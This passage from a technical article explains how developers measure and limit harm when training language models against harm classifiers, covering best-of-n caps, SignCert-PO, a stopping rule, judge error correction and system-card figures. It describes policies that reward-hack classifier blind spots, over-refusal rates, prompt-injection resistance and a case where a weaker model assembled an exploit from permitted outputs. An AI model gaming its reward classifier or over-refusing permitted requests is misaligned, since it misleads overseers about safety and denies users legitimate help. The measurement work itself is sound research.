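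**A cap on n** limits best-of-n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the n beyond which true reward declines. They replace each score with its percentile $u$ among the reference model's responses, where 1 is the best. The best of n responses has the density $n u^{n-1}$, so its expected true reward is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r_t(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

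where $r_t(u)$ is the average true reward at percentile $u$. A labelled sample gives an estimate of $r_t$, and their HedgeTune algorithm then finds the value of n at which $f$ stops rising. The developer doesn't have to run best-of-n at every setting.

They state that $f$ has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward, which seems too broad. Suppose that in the blind-spot example one response in 10,000 is a harmless canned apology that scores lower than everything else. True harm then falls to 0.35% at n = 2, rises to 11.5% at n = 1,000 and falls almost to zero at n = 100,000, when nearly every user gets the apology. The claim holds for best-of-n if true reward first rises and then falls with the percentile. A developer should check that condition before relying on a single turning point.

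The labels also have to cover enough of the lowest-scoring responses. At n = 1,000, the chosen response is among the lowest-scoring 0.3% of responses 95% of the time, and a random sample of 8,000 responses contains only about 24 from that group.

Khalaf and colleagues also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which chooses randomly among the n responses but favours those with better scores. In an artificial test where the proxy was wrong about the top 5% of responses, this version raised true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. With harm scores, converting to percentiles would remove the benefit of the floor, because it would spread the near-zero scores over most of the scale. Using raw scores in the softer version would avoid this.

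**Checking the sign of the advantage** is a way to give unreliable comparisons less influence. The sign determines whether training makes a response more or less likely. Many reward models compute the reward as a weighted sum of internal features, so Ono and colleagues ask how far those weights would have to change before the sign flipped:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

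Here $A_j$ is the advantage of response $j$, $h_j$ is its feature vector, and $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Responses whose advantage has a robust sign keep most of their influence, and those with $\Delta_j$ below $\epsilon$ have the sign of their advantage reversed.

When a 1-billion-parameter model wrote summaries, its win rate against human-written ones rose from 21% with Dr.GRPO to 60% with SignCert-PO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no gain on summaries but improved from 27% to 49% on general instructions. Ono and colleagues used the gold model both to choose each method's settings and to grade the results, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic. In the KL comparison with the smaller model, even stopping Dr.GRPO at its peak gold reward would have given a lower reward than SignCert-PO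 reached. But SignCert-PO also collapsed with a KL weight of 0.001, so it doesn't replace the KL penalty.

The method takes almost no extra computing time, but it may not detect a floor. A guard model's weighted sum of features is the log-odds, which can differ widely between two harmless responses, so the sign may look robust. Ono and colleagues also set $\epsilon$ relative to each batch, so some responses always count as reliable, even if every difference in the batch is noise.

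**Several classifiers** help against regressional and extremal errors that they don't share. Using their highest score is cautious, but it adds up their false alarms. For example, three classifiers that each wrongly flag a different 1% of harmless responses flag 3% together. Ono and colleagues tested a method that lowers the reward when three reward models disagree. It did worse than Dr.GRPO in all four summarisation settings and better in both settings with general instructions. The three models were smaller than the single reward model in the comparison, which may explain part of the worse performance on summarisation. Disagreement also can't reveal mistakes that the classifiers share.

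**Retraining the classifier** on the policy's own responses is the most direct remedy for extremal error. Ono and colleagues describe an earlier method that needs fewer new labels because it gives old training examples more weight if the current policy is likely to write them. Reweighting can't help with kinds of text missing from the old data, so those still need new labels. A retrained classifier also has a new scale, so the developer has to measure $t$ again.

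### A stopping rule

Before training, the developer measures $t$, sets aside a fixed set of prompts and decides how many additional refusals are acceptable. The rule is then:

1. Every 50 steps, measure the share of responses that score above $t$. Stop if it hasn't fallen over the last two checks.
2. Stop if refusals of harmless prompts have risen by more than the agreed amount, for example two percentage points, or if an independent classifier's average harm score has risen twice in a row.
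3. Each time the share above $t$ has halved, have people label a fresh sample that includes extra responses from the lowest scores. Continue only if the harm rate is clearly lower than at the last labelled checkpoint.
4. After stopping, return to the last checkpoint that passed the labelling test, or to the starting model if none did.

The third step requires evidence to continue training, but not to stop. Near the floor, further training can remove little harm but can still add a lot through a blind spot or hidden harm. If the developer of the three invented runs had labelled every checkpoint, runs B and C would have passed at step 100, when harmful responses had fallen from 32 to 12 in 4,000. Both would have failed at step 200, before the large increases in harm.

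This caution can mean rejecting a real improvement. Run A's fall from 32 harmful responses to 21 is probably real but could be chance, so the rule would reject it. Detecting a fall of that size with 80% probability would take about 13,000 random labels per checkpoint. A developer who can't collect that many may accept weaker evidence for the first checkpoint, when there is still plenty of detectable harm to remove, and apply the strict test afterwards.

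Only some of these restraints have been tried on harm scores. Kim and Kumar's experiments used a moderation score, and OpenAI's used a graded safety score. The evidence on harm for KL penalties is the GPT-2 toxicity experiment in which the policy wrote gibberish without one. The closest test of a threshold comes from Lee and colleagues, who used a safe/unsafe reward with a cut-off at 0.5. Missed harm rose in both runs, which fits the warning against setting $t$ too high but doesn't show that a low $t$ works. The evidence for SA-MRPO and for adding wrong solutions comes from mathematics and programming, and the evidence for HedgeTune and SignCert-PO from general reward models. Nobody appears to have tested the complete stopping rule on a harm score.

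## Judging a reported harm rate near zero

Suppose a developer reports that training cut a model's harm rate from 0.5% to 0.05%. Before concluding that the model is ten times safer, a reader should ask who scored the responses, which prompts the model answered, how many responses people checked, and how the refusal rate changed.

### Who scored the responses

If the classifier that provided the training reward also produced the 0.05%, the figure shows only that training lowered the score. A separate judge is better, but different judges can give very different results, as WildGuard and Qwen3-235B did for the Qwen team's hybrid model.

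A reader who knows how often a judge errs can correct the measured rate. Let $h$ be the true harm rate, $s$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful responses it flags) and $f$ its false positive rate (the share of harmless responses it flags). The measured rate $m$ combines correct flags and false alarms:

$$m = s\,h + f\,(1-h) \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, a measured rate of 1.2% implies a true rate of about 0.22%, so roughly five in six flags are false alarms.

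A judge with a 1% false positive rate should flag about 1% of responses even if none is harmful. If it flags only 0.5%, correcting for its errors gives a true rate of −0.56%, which is impossible. Either its false positive rate is lower on these responses, or the sample was unusual. The result doesn't mean that the true rate is zero, because this measurement can't distinguish a rate that low from zero.

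Small errors in the false positive rate also matter a great deal. These are the true rates implied by a measured 1.2% and a sensitivity of 90%:

| False positive rate | Implied true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.45% |
| 0.9% | 0.34% |
| 1.0% | 0.22% |
| 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1.2% | 0% |

Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 90% to 70% raises the corrected rate only from 0.22% to 0.29%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when $s - f$ is small. Here $s - f$ is 0.89, but the estimate is still unstable because $m$ and $f$ are nearly equal.

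Estimating a false positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 human-labelled harmless responses. For comparison, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's judgements of whether items from different reviewers were similar. GPT-5.4 judged 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs to be similar, so its false positive rate could be from about 0.7% to 9%. That range may be narrow enough when similar pairs are common, but it is too wide for estimating a harm rate near zero.

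The final confidence interval should include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for computing this interval and choosing which responses to label. When harm is rare, most of the labelled responses should be harmless, because the false positive rate matters most. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* instead redraws both error rates at random 10,000 times, using the observed rates. This can fail near zero. If labellers found no false positives, every redrawn false positive rate is also zero, so the interval is too narrow.

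For the announced rate of 0.05%, a false positive rate of zero would imply a true harm rate of 0.056%, while a false positive rate of 0.04% would imply a true harm rate of 0.011%. Having people read the flagged responses is much easier, since 0.05% of 100,000 responses is 50. This review removes the false alarms but doesn't find the harm that the judge missed.

### Error rates after training

A judge's error rates on ordinary text may not hold for a policy trained against it. Suppose that training replaces 95% of the responses a classifier flags with harmless ones that it doesn't flag, and leaves all other responses unchanged (the figures are invented):

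| Of 100,000 responses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 900 | 45 |
| Harmful but missed | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless but flagged | 990 | 50 |
| Measured harm rate | 1.89% | 0.095% |
| True harm rate | 1.00% | 0.145% |

The measured harm rate falls twentyfold and the true rate about sevenfold. The classifier hasn't changed, but its sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 31% because most of the harm it could detect is gone. Its false positive rate has dropped from 1% to 0.05%. Correcting the new measurement with the old error rates gives an estimated harm rate of about −1%.

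*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses the term "judge invariance" for the assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same across models. A judge that was not used in training is more likely to satisfy this assumption, but it may still miss the same kinds of harmful output as the training classifier.

The paper also describes an estimator called PPI++, which starts from the harm rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it:

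$$\hat h = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar y_{\text{labelled}}$ is the share of the labelled sample that people labelled harmful, $m_{\text{all}}$ and $m_{\text{labelled}}$ are the shares of all responses and of the labelled sample that the judge flags, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. If the labelled responses come from the trained policy, the estimate doesn't depend on old error rates. But if harm is rare, a random sample will contain very few harmful responses.

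### Which prompts the model answered

Developers report harm rates in system cards, documents that describe a new model's safety tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests them on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reports the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. It also measures over-refusal on harmless requests about the same sensitive subjects. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives these results:

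| Model | Harmless, API | Harmless, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) | 0% | 0.34% (±0.06) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (±0.16) | 98.54% (±0.14) | 0.09% (±0.02) | 0.47% (±0.08) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (±0.15) | 99.20% (±0.07) | 0.59% (±0.05) | 1.54% (±0.10) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (±0.21) | 99.54% (±0.07) | 0.01% (±0.01) | 0.59% (±0.08) |
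| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (±0.20) | – | 0.03% (±0.02) | – |

The API column shows results for the model on its own, and the claude.ai column shows results with the system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic uses on its consumer site. Fable 5.1's failure rate is 5.33% without the system prompt and 0.47% with it. This elevenfold difference involves no further training, so a reader should check that "before" and "after" figures use the same configuration.

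These failure rates don't estimate how often users receive harmful responses, because most users don't make such requests and Anthropic ran the tests without its additional production safeguards. Anthropic also graded the responses strictly, describing its grading as "deliberately conservative", and says that many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. In one, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer.

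A near-zero harm rate on single requests doesn't show how a model will behave in a longer conversation. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, accessed through the API, responded harmlessly to 99.28% (±0.20) of single requests about suicide and self-harm. It behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 69% (±9) of simulated conversations on the same subject. The two failure rates aren't directly comparable, because "appropriate" is a stricter standard than "harmless".

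A harm rate per response can also miss harm that users spread over several requests. Trajectory Labs, a company that tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, sent over 6,500 requests and obtained no complete working exploit from the model alone. But in three sessions, a weaker model assembled an exploit from generic, defensive or educational material that Fable 5.1 had written. Anthropic's policy allowed each of those requests, and Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results on their own.

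### When a test stops being informative

Once a model passes nearly every item in a test, the test is saturated and can't show further improvement. Anthropic describes Opus 5's 100% harmless rate on single child-safety requests as saturated. It has also retired Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, because several generations of Claude had scored at or near the maximum. Anthropic also replaces tests for reasons other than saturation. For Fable 5.1, it replaced its tests on influence operations with a broader set that also counts partial help as harmful.

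OpenAI introduced harder tests after its standard ones had become "relatively saturated". Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses challenging conversations from real use, chosen because existing models did not yet respond ideally to them. The error rates are useful for comparing models, but OpenAI warns that they don't represent average traffic. A model that fails 5% of the time on this test could fail much less often in ordinary use.

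Scores from a new test also can't be compared directly with scores from the one it replaced. Anthropic reported a harmless rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 96.34% for Opus 5, but the drop doesn't show that Claude has become less safe, because Anthropic updates its tests between releases. The reported figure can change even for the same model. Fable 5's over-refusal rate on claude.ai was 0.49% in the Opus 5 card and 0.59% in the Fable 5.1 card.

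A harm rate can also fall close to zero because the model was trained on cases similar to those in the test. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page try to redirect an agent, rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which means the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. But OpenAI used its GPT-Red approach, which relies on an automated attacker, both to train Astra and to test it, so some of the gain may not extend to other attacks. OpenAI generated half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks with an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

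### How many responses people checked

A random sample is inefficient for measuring rare harm, as the rule of three implies. Labelling more of the high-scoring responses, then weighting each group by its real share as before, gives a more precise estimate for the same effort. Here is an invented example with 100,000 responses and 3,000 labels:

| Harm score | Responses | Labelled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in total |
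|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | 500 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 9,500 | 700 | 4 | 54 |
| Below 0.001 | 90,000 | 1,800 | 1 | 50 |

The estimated harm rate is 304 in 100,000, or about 0.3%. The standard error is about 0.06 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for a random sample of 3,000.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lowest-scoring responses, which is why they need so many labels. The single harmful response found among them represents 50 others, and the 95% interval for the number of harmful responses there runs from about 1 to 280. For a fixed total number of labels, the standard error is smallest when the number in each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the group's harm rate. A large group can therefore need more labels than a small one even if its harm rate is much lower.

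A developer who labelled only the top group would miss about a third of the harmful responses. If training then cut the harmful responses in that group from 200 to 20 and left the other groups unchanged, the developer would report a tenfold reduction, but the total would have fallen from 304 to 124, a factor of about 2.5.

Some harmful responses are so rare that even 100,000 samples may contain none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response to a given prompt. It draws $k$ responses from a second model, $q$, which ideally writes harmful responses more often, and corrects for the difference:

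$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,j(x_i)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model under test, and $j(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge labels response $x_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that $q$ is 10,000 times more likely to produce than $\pi$ counts as one ten-thousandth of a response. The estimate is unreliable if $\pi$ produces some kinds of harmful responses that $q$ rarely produces.

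*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no second model. It samples partial responses from the original model and regularly shifts effort towards those that seem more likely to end in the rare event. In the paper's experiments on safety-related tasks, the method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

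These methods differ from red-teaming because they estimate a probability. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts it, "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". But these methods don't correct the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 and real harm is much rarer than that, most of the measured rate is false alarms, and more efficient sampling only measures that rate more precisely. The estimate also leaves out any harm that the judge always misses.

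Reported margins of error can mislead near 0% or 100%. Fable 5.1's harmless rate on child-safety requests was 99.90% (±0.15) through the API, so the interval extends to an impossible 100.05%. Opus 5's rate of 100% has no margin, although a perfect result on a finite sample is still uncertain. On another test, Opus 5 declined all 300 election-related requests that broke Anthropic's policy. If each prompt is counted once, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit for the failure rate on such requests at about 1%.

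Repeating a prompt improves an estimate of the harm rate less than adding a new one. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, but those 610 responses provide less information than 610 independent ones if the prompt largely determines whether a model refuses. The success rate of an attack also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. On a benchmark of hidden instructions, the chance of a successful attack on Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts.

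### What happened to refusals

To rule out refusal collapse, the announcement should include the same model version's over-refusal rate on harmless requests that look risky. Anthropic measured this for Fable 5.1 and found that over-refusal rose from 0% to only 0.34% with the system prompt, so the model's high harmless rate on claude.ai didn't come from widespread refusal.

One rate can't simply be subtracted from the other, because one is a share of harmful requests and the other is a share of harmless ones. Suppose one in 1,000 sensitive requests is harmful. Among 100,000 sensitive requests, the system prompt would then prevent about five harmful responses and add about 340 unnecessary refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how severe those five responses would have been, which neither rate measures.

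A low over-refusal rate doesn't rule out evasive answers, because Anthropic counts only cases where the model declined to engage. OpenAI reports that Astra was safer on harmful requests than its predecessors, more helpful on legitimate ones, and less likely to add excessive caveats.

Refusals can also fall too far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely over-refused and that it responded harmlessly to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. As an agent, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often.
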